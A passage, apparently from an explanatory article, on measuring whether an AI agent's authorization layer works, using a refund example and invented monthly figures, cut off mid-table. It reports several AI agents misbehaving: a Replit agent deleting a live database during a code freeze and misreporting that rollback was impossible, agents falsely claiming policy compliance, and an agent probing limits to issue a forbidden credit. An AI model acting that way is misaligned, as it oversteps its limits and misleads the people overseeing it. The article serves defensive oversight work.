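# Measuring whether an AI agent's authorization layer works: denials, replays, unknown outcomes, unauthorized effects and delay

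## What is an agent's authorization layer, and where can it fail?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, which are functions that look up an order, send an email, delete a file or pay out money. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, other software runs the call and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. An *authorization layer* is the software between the agent and its tools that decides whether each call may run and enforces the decision.

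The authorization layer matters more as agents gain access to more systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions. The security project OWASP ranks "excessive agency" third in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

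### The life of one refund

Suppose a software company runs one support agent for many online shops. Each shop is a *tenant*, a customer organisation whose data must be kept separate from every other tenant's in a shared system. A customer of one shop writes that her lamp arrived broken and she wants her $60 back. The agent finds the order and writes a call to the refund tool with the order number and the amount. At this point it is only a *proposed call*, and no money has moved.

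The layer now checks the call against the *policy*, the rules for what the agent may do. The policy here might allow refunds only on this shop's own orders, cap them at what the customer paid, and require a manager's approval above some amount. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, separates two jobs in this check. A *policy decision point* evaluates the policy to decide whether to allow the call, and a *policy enforcement point* carries out that decision by releasing the call or holding it back. The two may run in the same program or on different machines, and one can fail while the other works. For example, the decision point may correctly refuse a call that still reaches the payment company by another route.

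*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a finished OpenID standard, defines how the enforcement point and the decision point exchange messages. The enforcement point sends a subject (who is asking), an action, a resource and, if useful, some context such as the time of day. The decision point returns true or false, and if it returns false, the request "MUST NOT be permitted to go forward". An agent product usually needs a third option besides allow and deny, which is to ask a person. The standard has no third value, so a product that uses it has to send that answer as a refusal with extra information attached.

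If the decision is to ask, the call waits for a manager's approval. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, ties each approval to one exact effect. Approving "sort this customer out" would let the agent choose the amount and possibly the recipient. Each approval contains a fingerprint of the request, the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a random number that works only once. Just before the call runs, the software checks that the facts the manager saw are still true.

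The next step is *admission*, the recorded moment at which the layer releases the call to the remote service. Admission doesn't show that the call succeeded. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing agent permissions in which an admitted attempt counts against the agent's quota even if its outcome is unknown, because the tool may fail after admission.

The payment company then processes the request and sends back an acknowledgement, which can get lost. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) explain in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, that a program whose request has timed out can't tell whether the server did the work or whether trying again is safe. Their remedy is the *idempotency key*, a label sent with a request so that the service carries it out at most once, however often it arrives. According to *Idempotent requests*, a developer guide from the payment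 company Stripe, a retry with the same key doesn't create a second refund. But on the older version of its interface, Stripe can delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it then treats a request with the same key as new.

Settlement comes last, when the money reaches the customer. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the customer sees the credit roughly 5 to 10 business days after the request. Her bank can still reject the refund, and then the money may take up to 30 days to come back and the shop has to find another way to pay her. An agent that closes the ticket on the acknowledgement will usually be right, but when it is wrong, the customer will probably be the first to notice.

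### When the check cannot run

Sometimes an authorization check cannot run because the decision point is down or the manager is asleep. A layer *fails closed* if it then refuses the call, and *fails open* if it allows it. Gazitt and colleagues make refusal the default when an individual evaluation hits an error. Fatmi (2026) tested 200 cases of timeouts and emergency stops in *Faramesh*, a prototype layer for agents, and all 200 ended in a refusal or a deferral.

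A layer can pass that kind of test and still fail open inside a single rule. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a system that turns a written policy into automatic rules, and they point out that a rule's phrasing determines what happens when a fact is missing. The rule "block until the customer has confirmed" blocks a call if the system has no record of a confirmation, but "block if the ticket is basic economy" allows the call if the system doesn't know the ticket class. The same database outage would therefore make the first rule block the call and the second allow it without an error message.

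An authorization layer can also block legitimate work, for example when a reviewer never answers a request. *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells builders to plan for this so that the blocked work doesn't go unnoticed.

### Why the model's own judgement is not the enforcement point

The simplest design is to write the policy into the prompt and trust the model to follow it. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock writes that "the prompt is not a perimeter." An email or web page that the agent reads can contain instructions that change its behaviour (an attack known as prompt injection), and a model can also make an unsafe call without any attacker.

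The UT Austin slides describe how an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database during a declared code freeze in July 2025, deleting records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The freeze existed only as instructions to the model, while the agent's credentials still gave it access to the live system. The agent then reported that rollback was impossible, but a restore worked.

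Yu and colleagues measured the gap in simulated customer service. Their agent, a model with 26 billion parameters, had the policy in its prompt but still broke clauses that the test could check in 66.3% of the airline calls that changed something and 30.8% of the retail ones. With a gate outside the model, the rates fell to 2.6% and 6.9%. The 66.3% figure drops to 36.8% if the policy is read as letting a single customer confirmation cover a batch of changes. With the gate, the airline agent made 116 calls that changed something, compared with 353 without it, yet it completed tasks more consistently over repeated trials.

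That is a small model, and stronger ones may well break fewer rules. Surapani and colleagues accept that better training reduces how often models propose forbidden calls, and they want it as a first filter. But the argument for an outside gate also rests on two limits of training. A trained model follows the rules only with some probability, and training leaves no record that anyone applied a policy to a particular call.

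The agent's own account can't replace that record either. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10. Because the rate varies a lot by model, an operator can't assume that an agent's report is accurate. In an example closer to the lamp, from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), one model told a customer that Finance had approved a full refund. A gate on the refund tool would not have caught this, because the promise was in the text of the reply.

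OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that downstream systems check authorization on every request, and AWS lists relying on the agent's own judgement as a mistake. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, three common toolkits for building agents. By default, none of them checks the actual values in a call against a policy before running it, so a team that installs one and adds nothing has no authorization layer to measure.

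### Decisions against effects

An *effect* is a change that actually happened in the outside system, such as a refund paid. Setting decisions against effects gives four cells:

| | Effect happened | Effect did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowed** | Finished work. The failure here is a *false allow*: the policy, rightly applied, would have refused the call or asked a person. | Failed execution: the service was down, or the bank sent the money back. |
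| **Refused** | Enforcement failure: the layer refused the call and it ran anyway. | A call stopped. The failure here is a *false denial*: the call was legitimate. |

It is always an urgent fault if a refund goes out after the authorization layer refused it, because it means that refusing an action doesn't reliably stop it. When an allowed refund never happens, the remote service is more often at fault than the layer, though the customer is left without the money in either case.

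False allows and false denials are harder to find. In the logs a false allow looks exactly like finished work, and a false denial looks like protection. To tell them apart somebody has to take the facts of the case and apply the policy again. The table also counts an effect only as a yes or a no, so a refund paid twice on one approval lands in the same cell as an ordinary refund. (A call still waiting for its manager belongs in neither row yet.)

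Two cases don't fit the table. One is the *unknown outcome*, where the layer admitted the call but there is not yet evidence whether the effect happened. It needs to be counted separately, because recording it as "did not happen" may lead to a second refund, and recording it as "happened" may leave the customer without any refund.

The other is an effect that never passed through the layer, so there is no decision to put in a row. The UT Austin slides describe how this happens in a grading system. When the program's own code contacts the university's course software, that isn't a tool call, so none of the agent's permission rules apply to it. Refunds can bypass the layer too, because Stripe lets staff issue them by hand from a web dashboard as well as through the programming interface. A refund with no matching admission may be an employee's normal work, or it may come from an agent holding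 a key it should never have had. The layer's log has no entry in either case, so the search has to start from the *effect record*, the remote service's own list of what happened.

*Coverage* is the share of consequential effects that passed through the layer. Fatmi computes a close relative of it, counting attempts to execute where coverage counts effects:

coverage = 1 − (executions without a valid authorization ÷ all attempts to execute)

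His prototype scored 0.9993 in normal running and 0.9987 when he added deliberate attempts to get around it. He attributes the shortfall in normal running to faults and malformed requests that the test injected. These are good figures, but they come from a favourable setting, a single workstation where the test software could observe the attempts it was counting. A company with a live product can't observe attempts this way, so it must get the denominator from outside the layer.

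How much a check misses depends partly on where it runs. Surapani and colleagues list six places: beside the model, in the software that runs the agent, in a wrapper around each tool, at a gateway or tool server, in the operating system's sandbox, and inside the remote service. A guard beside the model can inspect the tool and its arguments, but it misses any call that takes another path. A check inside the payment service is much harder to bypass, but it often has only the identity of the credential's owner, with no information about the customer or the lamp. Surapani and colleagues recommend using checks in several of these places together.

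### What the customer sees

A customer who asks a support desk for a refund sees only the outcome, not the decision point behind it. She may get the refund, a message that a manager must review the request, or a refusal. Sometimes she gets two credits, which the authorization layer may not have caused. Stripe warns that with bank debits, a shop may issue a refund while the customer's bank opens a dispute over the same payment, and she may be credited twice. These outcomes are all part of how the product behaves, so the measurements have to cover whether legitimate work gets finished as well as whether forbidden work gets stopped.

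A layer that refuses everything never produces a false allow, so it would look good on safety measures alone, such as a count of blocked calls. Yu and colleagues' system came close to this by accident in a test with a telecom company's policy. The policy told agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The system turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. When the researchers replayed the rule over recorded conversations in which the agent had completed its task, it refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

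They caught that rule before it went live. The harder cases are rules that stop both attacks and ordinary work. In a simulated banking test, their gate cut successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks that drop could be chance. In a simulated workplace chat, a repair to one rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also cut success on ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. An operator who tracked only attacks would have shipped the repair and learned from users that the agent was failing most of its ordinary tasks.

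## What must be recorded for each tool call?

An operator who wants to know whether an authorization layer worked last month depends on what the software wrote down at the time. If the log entry for the broken lamp is only "refund, $60, success", nobody can tell whether a manager approved it, which version of the policy allowed it, or whether the same approval also paid for a second refund. Answering those questions takes more fields:

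| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Permission ID | Finding one approval or customer request that led to two refunds |
| Action ID | Counting the refunds the agent meant to make, however often the software sent each one |
| Attempt ID | Counting retries and finding the one that timed out |
| Remote receipt, such as the payment company's refund number | Matching the action to the effect record |
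| Tenant | Finding calls that reached for another shop's data |
| Arguments, such as order and amount | Applying the policy again to find false allows and false denials |
| Policy version | Checking a decision against the rules in force at the time |
| Model and agent version | Linking a change in behaviour to a new release |
| Decision and reason | Separating refusals under a rule from refusals caused by missing facts |
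| Timestamps for proposal, decision, admission, response and settlement | Measuring delay at each stage and the age of unknown outcomes |
| Final outcome, with the evidence for it | Separating refunds that happened, refunds that didn't and refunds nobody is sure about |

*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) specifies many of these fields. It is one person's draft of an internet standard, so products may never adopt it, but it explains unusually clearly what goes wrong when a field is missing. Its request message has no dedicated field for the tenant or the model version, so a product that serves many shops would have to add both.

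The tenant field needs both the shop whose customer started the conversation and the shop that owns the order in the call. With only one of them, a refund on another shop's order looks like any other refund.

Saha recommends recording the policy version as a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the policy's content. Without it, somebody could raise the refund limit, issue a large refund and restore the old limit, and the log would contain no sign of the change. Some decisions can't be checked from the policy alone. If a shop has a daily refund budget, the layer can allow a refund in the morning and correctly deny an identical one in the afternoon, so the record also needs the amount left in the budget.

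Saha attaches exactly one machine-readable reason to every decision. The draft also advises against recording a database outage in the layer as a routine denial, because nobody could tell a fault from a policy decision.

The outcome needs at least two entries, one before the layer releases the call and one once the software has a result. If the software crashes in between, the log contains an admission with no result, which an operator can search for. A single entry at the end would leave no trace of such a call. Saha allows four results: success, failure, not attempted and timeout. "Timeout" means that the software attempted the call but the outcome is unknown. When evidence turns up days later, the operator adds a new entry and keeps the old one unchanged, so the log shows both how many outcomes were unknown at first and how many still are.

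### Why one identifier is not enough

Suppose the customer had bought two lamps in one order, at $60 each, and both arrived broken. The first refund request times out, so the software sends it again, and this time the payment company confirms the refund. The agent then refunds the second lamp. With separate identifiers (all invented here), the log looks like this:

| Request | Permission | Action | Attempt | Receipt | Result |
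|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lamp | P1 | A1 | T1 | none | Timed out |
| First lamp, sent again | P1 | A1 | T2 | R1 | Paid |
| Second lamp | P2 | A2 | T3 | R2 | Paid |

The customer is owed two refunds, and the action column has two different values. If the log had only attempt IDs, it would appear to show three refunds, because the retry would look like a new action. It would appear to show just one if it had only the order number. The retry would then be merged with the first request and the timeout would be lost, so the count of unknown outcomes would be too low.

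The mistake can also cause wrong payments if the software uses this identifier as the idempotency key. If every attempt gets a new key, the payment company can't recognise a retry and may pay for the first lamp twice. If the key is the order number, the company may treat the second lamp as a repeat of the first, leaving the customer $60 short. Each action should therefore have its own key, which is reused for every attempt at that action.

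Saha suggests deriving the key instead from the identifier of the permit, which is the layer's release of one call. This works if the same released call reaches the payment company twice. But a permit covers only one attempt, so if the software gets a new permit after a timeout, the key changes and no longer prevents a second refund. Saha's draft therefore forbids the retry unless the software can establish that the first attempt had no effect. A key tied to the action seems safer, because it still works when a badly written retry breaks that rule.

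The layer can also block an action that a person has approved. After a manager approves a waiting refund, the layer has to decide on it again because the facts may have changed. Under Saha's rules, the layer repeats its original answer when a request reuses an ID it has already decided on. If the approved refund reuses its old ID, that answer is "ask a person", and the refund never goes out.

### What OpenTelemetry standardises

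A team can take some of its field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for *telemetry*, the data that software produces about its own running. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one timed operation, and a *trace* links the spans that belong to one task. The project's conventions for generative AI give standard names to a span's attributes, so different monitoring products can interpret them the same way.

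OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the official list of attributes, includes names for the tool, the individual call, its arguments and its result. It also includes names for the agent's version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that responded. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from the database company Greptime, explains that the two models can differ because a request for a general model name may go to a specific dated version. An operator who records only the requested name could miss a change of model.

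Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for messages between agents and the servers that provide tools. For these calls, OpenTelemetry's *MCP* adds the type of request, the session, the protocol version and the address of any resource involved. According to Greptime, the agent and the MCP server used to produce separate traces with nothing to connect them. A design document finalised by the MCP project addresses this by putting the trace's identifiers in a set place in each message, so an operator can follow a call from the agent to the tool server. The trace usually doesn't include the payment company's own records, so the receipt number is still necessary.

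The conventions are not stable yet, so names can still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that in June 2026, version 1.42.0 of the project's general conventions moved the generative AI definitions to their own repository, and the MCP conventions moved there too. The new repository had no official release as of 21 August, and Wang's article, published on 6 October, lists its status as "Development".

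Different versions can also run side by side. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells makers of tools built on version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep producing the old format unless a user switches to the new one. Two agents in the same company may therefore use different names for the same thing. In *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, a practitioner's post in Chinese, Fngi (2026) warns that a dashboard which filters on a renamed attribute can lose part of its data without an error message. On a chart of denials, the missing data would look like a drop in denials. Fngi recommends converting names to one standard form before the data reaches the dashboard, and checking regularly that the expected data is still arriving.

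The bigger problem for authorization is missing attributes. At the time of the move, the conventions' official list had none for the tenant, the layer's decision, the reason for that decision, the policy version, a person's approval or the idempotency key. In a commentary on the conventions, TinyFish similarly complains that they identify the version of the agent that ran but not who authorized it to act, and that they provide no way to tie an approval to the action it covered.

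The existing tool call ID and error attributes don't fill the gap. The tool call ID arrives with each call in the model's output, so if the model writes the refund call again after a timeout, the new call will normally have a new ID and the retry will look like a new action. The error attribute can have the value "timeout", but an operator who counts every error as a failure will record some paid refunds as unpaid.

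Vendors have started to add spans for security checks. Google Cloud's *View Model Armor trace spans* describes one for its *guardrail*, a check on content or actions, and warns that the attribute names may change. Microsoft has a similar span in its OpenTelemetry software and recommends attaching it to the operation that the check protects, such as a tool call. A span like this could hold the authorization layer's decision. Until the attribute names are stable, a team will probably have to define its own authorization fields and record which version of the conventions it used for the other fields.

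Even with the right fields, traces shouldn't be the only copy of the authorization record. Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If a company kept one trace in ten, about nine in ten of its refunds would seem to have no authorization decision. Tool arguments can also contain personal data, and Greptime notes that software should record them only when privacy policies permit. But without arguments such as the order and the amount, nobody can check whether a refund was within the policy. A separate log solves both problems if it has an entry for every call and stricter limits on who can read it. The trace ID can link the log entries to the traces.

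### One invented month

The invented figures below describe one month of the refund agent's work. Each proposed refund counts once, even if the software sent it several times.

| Invented month | Refunds |
|---|---:|
| **Proposed** | **100,000** |
| Allowed automatically | 90,000 |
| Denied automatically | 4,000 |
| Sent to a person | 6,000 |
| – approved | 5,700 |
| – rejected | 200 |
| – expired without an answer | 100 |
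| **Admitted** (90,000 + 5,700) | **95,700** |
| Confirmed done | 94,500 |
| Confirmed not done | 900 |
| Unknown at first | 300 |
| – later proved done | 240 |
| – later proved not done | 40 |
| – still open | 20 |
| **Done and accounted for** (94,500 + 240) | **94,740** |
| **In the effect record** | **94,790** |
| Unexplained difference | 50 |
| – duplicates | 35 |
| – no decision on file | 15 |

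The counts down to 94,740 come from the operator's records and the evidence that settled the unknown outcomes. The payment company lists 94,790 refunds, 50 more than the operator can account for. Of those 50, 35 are second refunds for actions that should have produced only one. The other 15 have no recorded decision.

The operator can separate those two groups only because the payment company's entries include an identifier that can be traced to the action. Without it, the operator would know that 50 refunds were unexplained, but not whether to look for a fault in the retry code or a way to bypass the authorization layer.

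### Coverage and why the layer's log cannot measure it

Coverage counts only consequential effects, which change something that matters outside the agent, as a refund or a deleted file does and an order lookup usually doesn't. The formula is:

coverage = consequential effects that passed through the layer ÷ all consequential effects

In the invented month, 15 of the 94,790 refunds had no decision on file:

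coverage = (94,790 − 15) ÷ 94,790 = 94,775 ÷ 94,790 = 99.98%

The 35 duplicates count as covered because each one traces back to an action that the layer had decided on. They are still faults, since one permission led to two refunds. Subtracting all 50 would give 99.95%, but that figure would combine duplicates with refunds that bypassed the layer, and the two problems have different causes and need different repairs.

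The 20 open refunds hardly affect the result. If the payment company later lists all 20 as paid, the numerator and denominator both rise by 20, and coverage is still 99.98%.

An operator who calculated coverage from the layer's log alone would get 100% every month, because the log contains only calls that reached the layer. A refund that bypassed the layer would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Saha acknowledges this limit in the draft, writing that a route outside the layer is beyond the protocol's "ability to detect".

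Missing log entries are also hard to interpret. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Similarly, a refund with no recorded decision may have bypassed the layer, or the layer may have approved it and then lost the record. Saha's draft largely rules out a lost record by requiring the layer to save it before releasing the call. If a product follows this rule and doesn't delete old entries, a missing decision is strong evidence of a bypass.

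Coverage also falls for a harmless reason if the denominator includes refunds from the effect record that shop staff issued by hand. Giving the agent its own credential at the payment company makes its refunds easier to identify. But a filter on that credential would hide any refund the agent made with somebody else's key, so the operator should check the excluded refunds before dropping them. If all 15 in the invented month turned out to be ordinary staff refunds, coverage of the agent's own refunds would be 100%.

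The 99.98% also applies only to refunds. If the same agent sends emails and edits orders, those actions each need their own effect record, because emails could bypass the layer even when nearly every refund passes through it. The percentage also doesn't reflect the amounts involved. The 15 uncovered refunds would total $900 at $60 each but $75,000 at $5,000 each, with the same coverage. It makes sense to report the number of uncovered effects and their total value next to the percentage.

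High coverage doesn't mean that the decisions were right. A layer that allowed every refund it received could reach 100%.

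## What do denials show, and how should they be broken down?

The *denial rate* is the share of proposed calls that the authorization layer refuses:

denial rate = proposed calls denied ÷ all proposed calls

In the invented month, the layer refused 4,000 of 100,000 proposed refunds, or 4%. This figure excludes the 200 refunds that managers rejected and the 100 that expired, because those depend on how people handle approvals.

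An operator can't tell from a 4% denial rate alone whether the layer works. The rate could be low because the agent seldom proposes a refund it shouldn't, because the policy allows almost everything, or because forbidden refunds bypass the layer. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under security restrictions like those many companies use. They point out that when an agent anticipates the policy and never tries a blocked operation, there is no denial to count.

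A high denial rate is just as ambiguous. The agent may be under attack, a tool description may leave out a required field, or the policy service may be down. Sometimes denials are part of the procedure. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested a drug-safety system in which an agent had to register in each new session before it could query the US drug regulator's data. Their layer denied 40 queries in 15 trials, each time with a message to register first. All 15 trials ended with the right answer.

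The denial rate also depends on which tasks the agent is given. Under the strictest policy that Davidovich and colleagues tested, five of the 88 tasks produced about half of all denials, and 14 produced none. A refund agent's denial rate could therefore rise because customers asked for different things that month, even if neither the agent nor the policy had changed.

### The 4,000 denials by reason

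The denials become useful once the operator splits them by reason, because different people have to act on them:

| Reason (invented month) | Denials | Share of proposed refunds | Who acts first |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Malformed call | 1,800 | 1.80% | Agent developers, who fix the tool description or the code that fills in arguments |
| No policy matched | 1,000 | 1.00% | Policy owner, who adds a rule or confirms the refusal |
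| Explicitly forbidden | 600 | 0.60% | Security and product teams, who look for attacks and bad instructions |
| Policy service unreachable | 400 | 0.40% | Engineers on call |
| Replay | 150 | 0.15% | Owners of the retry and approval code |
| Another tenant's data | 50 | 0.05% | Security team |
| **Total** | **4,000** | **4.00%** | |

Only the denials of forbidden refunds, replays and attempts to access another tenant's data stopped forbidden actions. These total 800, or 0.8 percentage points of the 4% denial rate. An operator who claimed that the layer had stopped 4,000 dangerous refunds would be overstating the number of forbidden actions it stopped by a factor of five.

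Changes in the total denial rate also don't reliably reflect changes in security. If a better tool description turned all 1,800 malformed calls into valid refunds, the rate would fall to 2.2% with no change in security. If attempts to access other tenants' data doubled from 50 to 100, the rate would rise only from 4.00% to 4.05%, which is too small a change to notice on a chart.

Malformed calls are common in experiments as well. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) put a layer between simulated customer-service tools and five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The layer stopped 1,702 calls, of which 551 were malformed. Nearly all of those came from telecom agents that tried to use tools they didn't have, on the customer's own phone. Stronger models may make this mistake less often, but fixing it is the developers' job either way.

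One label can still cover two problems. Sankar and colleagues counted 572 "authorization failures", of which 338 were changes the customer hadn't confirmed and 268 involved something the customer didn't own (some were both). An agent can fix a missing confirmation by asking the customer, but someone should investigate why it tried to access another person's order.

The 600 explicit refusals are cases where the layer worked, but they are still worth examining. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) had simulated customers try to talk retail agents into breaking policy. One agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, correctly refused twice to issue a store credit. The customer then suggested that the agent's records were out of date, and the agent called the store-credit tool to see whether the system would reject the request. The system did not reject it, and the customer received a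 $129.99 credit. A layer that enforced the policy would have explicitly denied that call, so some of the 600 refusals could come from agents testing the limits under pressure from a customer.

The 400 outage refusals contain no information about the agent. In Sankar and colleagues' experiment, 72 of the 1,702 stopped calls were similar, because the software that gathers facts for the policy check had failed.

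A call can also fail several checks. Palumbo and colleagues sorted 246 denied customer-service calls into five categories and got 269 entries. If a product records only the first failed check, the order of the checks affects the totals. A malformed refund on another shop's order would count as malformed if the format check ran first, and the figure of 50 would be too low. It seems best to count each call under its most serious failure and list the other failed checks in a separate field.

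### Reason codes in real systems

In December 2025, Kanno tried a preview of Amazon's policy service on a refund tool with a $1,000 limit (*Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, 2025). The mode Kanno used records decisions without enforcing them, so a $2,000 refund went through, but the service recorded the decision as "DENY". The reason given was "Policy evaluation denied due to no determining policies", and the list of determining policies was empty.

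Most shop owners would consider a refund of twice the limit forbidden. But the rule probably just permitted refunds under $1,000, so no rule applied to the larger one and the service refused it by default. In the invented month, a refusal like this would be among the 1,000 with no matching policy rather than the 600 explicitly forbidden. The policy owner could separate such refusals from the others with no matching policy by adding a rule that forbids refunds above the limit. Until then, the 0.8 points may be an underestimate.

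It also matters where the system records the reason for a denial. The ordinary log entries for Kanno's $500 and $2,000 refunds looked alike, and only the trace contained the decision. The trace listed the authorization request as a success, with the normal web status code 200, because the policy service had answered properly. A monitor that counted failed requests to the service would have missed the denial.

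GitLab's documentation for its agent platform describes a `denial_reason` field for users who may not use its tool server and a `failure_reason` field for tool calls that went wrong. Separating them helps because a refused connection never becomes a tool call. The platform also checks whether the session has approval for each tool call. But the documentation lists a counter of that check's yes and no results as missing, so engineers have no running total from which to compute a refusal rate.

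### Counting one intention that the agent retries

Suppose the agent sends the same refund ten times and the layer refuses it each time. That is one denied action and ten denied calls. Each refund counts once in the invented month, so this one adds one to the 4,000.

Counting calls instead can change the result a lot. If the software had made ten attempts at each of the 400 requests refused because of the outage, a dashboard that counted every attempt would show 7,600 denials among 103,600 attempts. The denial rate would be 7.3% instead of 4%, though no more customers would have missed a refund. Refusals of forbidden actions would fall from a fifth of all denials to about a tenth.

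Real agents do retry this much. When Sankar and colleagues' layer refused calls without an explanation, the models made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, runs that hit the network restrictions averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit the limits on administrator rights. Network denials made up 90.5% of the total, but that share understates how often runs hit the other restrictions, since 500 runs hit the network limits and 283 hit the limits on administrator rights.

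They attribute 62% of the network denials to repeated attempts at a destination the policy had already blocked, with up to 86 repeats for a single destination. Some of these repeats may not have been the agents' choice, because programs that install software often retry automatically, and the records don't distinguish those retries from the agents' own.

Grouping by action ID works unless the model writes the call again and the new call gets a new ID. In that case, the operator can group by conversation, tool and order line. The operator should leave the amount out of the grouping, because an agent that asks for $500, then $450, then $400 is still after the same refund. A long run of different amounts may mean the agent is searching for the limit.

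Reporting both denied actions and denied calls is useful. The number of denied actions is the better guide to how many customers the refusals affected. A jump in denied calls with no change in denied actions usually means a retry loop, which costs money and puts load on the policy service.

Some refunds go through after an initial refusal, for example once the customer confirms the amount. In the invented month these count as allowed, so all 4,000 denials are final. Measuring how often agents recover from a refusal requires recording the first refusal as well.

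### Estimating false denials

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the rate of false denials, which it calls the "over-defense rate":

false-denial rate = legitimate effects denied ÷ all legitimate effects

In a test, the researchers know which effects are legitimate. An operator has to find out, and the usual way is to have people review a random sample of denials. Sampling each reason separately works better than one sample of everything, because the reasons differ so much. An invented review of the month's denials might come out like this:

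| Reason | Denials | Reviewed | Legitimate among those reviewed | Estimated false denials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No policy matched | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 300 |
| Explicitly forbidden | 600 | 200 | 10 | 30 |
| Policy service unreachable | 400 | 400 | 380 | 380 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **800** | **450** | **710** |

The outage refusals don't need to be sampled, because software can apply the policy to all 400 once the service is back. With a sample of 200, the estimate of 300 is rough, and the true number is probably between about 240 and 360.

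These 710 false denials are 17.8% of all 4,000 denials, which is the percentage a policy owner needs to judge whether a typical refusal is trustworthy. The false-denial rate divides the same 710 by all legitimate refund requests. If all 95,700 admitted refunds were legitimate, the rate is 710 ÷ 96,410, or 0.7%, which is closer to a customer's chance of being wrongly refused.

The table leaves out the 1,800 malformed calls. The layer correctly refused them, since nobody can pay a refund with no amount, but many of the customers behind them were probably owed money. An operator should count those unfinished requests under a separate name. Replays and attempts on other tenants' data need their own checks.

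Appeals also help an operator find false denials, but they are a poor way to estimate how common false denials are. If 50 customers challenge a refusal and 40 win, the operator has found 40 false denials and can repair the rules behind them. It doesn't follow that 80% of all denials are false, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. Other customers give up or never learn that a rule stopped their refund.

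A guard can be right to refuse a call made for an honest customer. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested a guard in which a language model compares each call with a checklist. It blocked at least one call in 24.7% of conversations with honest customers. Some of those calls were unauthorized, and others passed once the agent had completed a missing step. In 8.1% of the conversations, the guard blocked an authorized call and never let it through. The agent failed the task in 100 of those 101 conversations.

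In one of them, the back office had already approved a refund, and an entry in the customer's profile proved it. The agent checked the entry, read the details back to the customer and got a clear yes. The guard blocked the refund three times because it required separate proof that somebody had reviewed the claim, although under the shop's policy the entry was that proof. A reviewer who read only the reason given for the denial, an incomplete claim review, would probably have judged the denial correct.

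Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tested a guard with fixed rules, which made no false denials of this kind. But it couldn't read the conversation, so it missed violations that could be detected only there. Forbidden calls or unauthorized changes got through in 8.4% of attacks with the fixed-rule guard, compared with 6.6% with the checklist guard and 17.3% with no guard.

False denials often come from settings or wording that an operator can change:

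- **The check doesn't suit the input.** *Parallax* (2026) reports a test with 50 legitimate actions. The default settings blocked none of them and the maximum-security settings blocked 18. A classifier trained on the text of prompt injections caused 14 of the 18, each time with a confidence of 1.00, so a high confidence score was no protection.
- **The rule matches the wrong word.** In *SafeClaw-R* (2026), the layer wrongly blocked or held back 7 of 205 safe operations in Google's office software. One rule treated "discard drafts" as risky because it looked for the noun and ignored the verb.
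- **The rule is vague.** Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, added examples and counterexamples to the rules that models use to judge tool calls. For one model, unnecessary interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions, while it caught 98.2% of violations instead of 89.3%. Beno works for a vendor, and the calls were synthetic, but the result suggests that fewer false denials need not mean more false allows.

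A test set that lacks legitimate cases can miss every false denial. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's policy into formal rules five times, and 8 of 75 later trials failed, 7 of them because the rules wrongly blocked a cancellation on the same task. The main error was a rule that required an approved reason for every cancellation, when the airline required one only for cancellations under travel insurance. The recorded decisions used to check the translations included three cancellations, all of which deserved refusal, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have passed.

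### What agents do after a refusal

Agents often complete a task even after the authorization layer refuses a call. Palumbo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, four times each with their layer and four times without it. The agents had the written policy in their prompts either way. The layer refused at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials and 131 of 1,368 retail trials. The agents still completed the task in 76.5% of the airline trials with a refusal and 82.4% of the retail ones.

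The researchers then split the results into pairs of one task and one model. They put a pair in the "any denial" group if the layer had refused a call in any of its four trials, and compared the same pairs with and without the layer:

| Group | Pairs | Trials that succeeded: without → with the layer | Pairs with all four trials successful: without → with the layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
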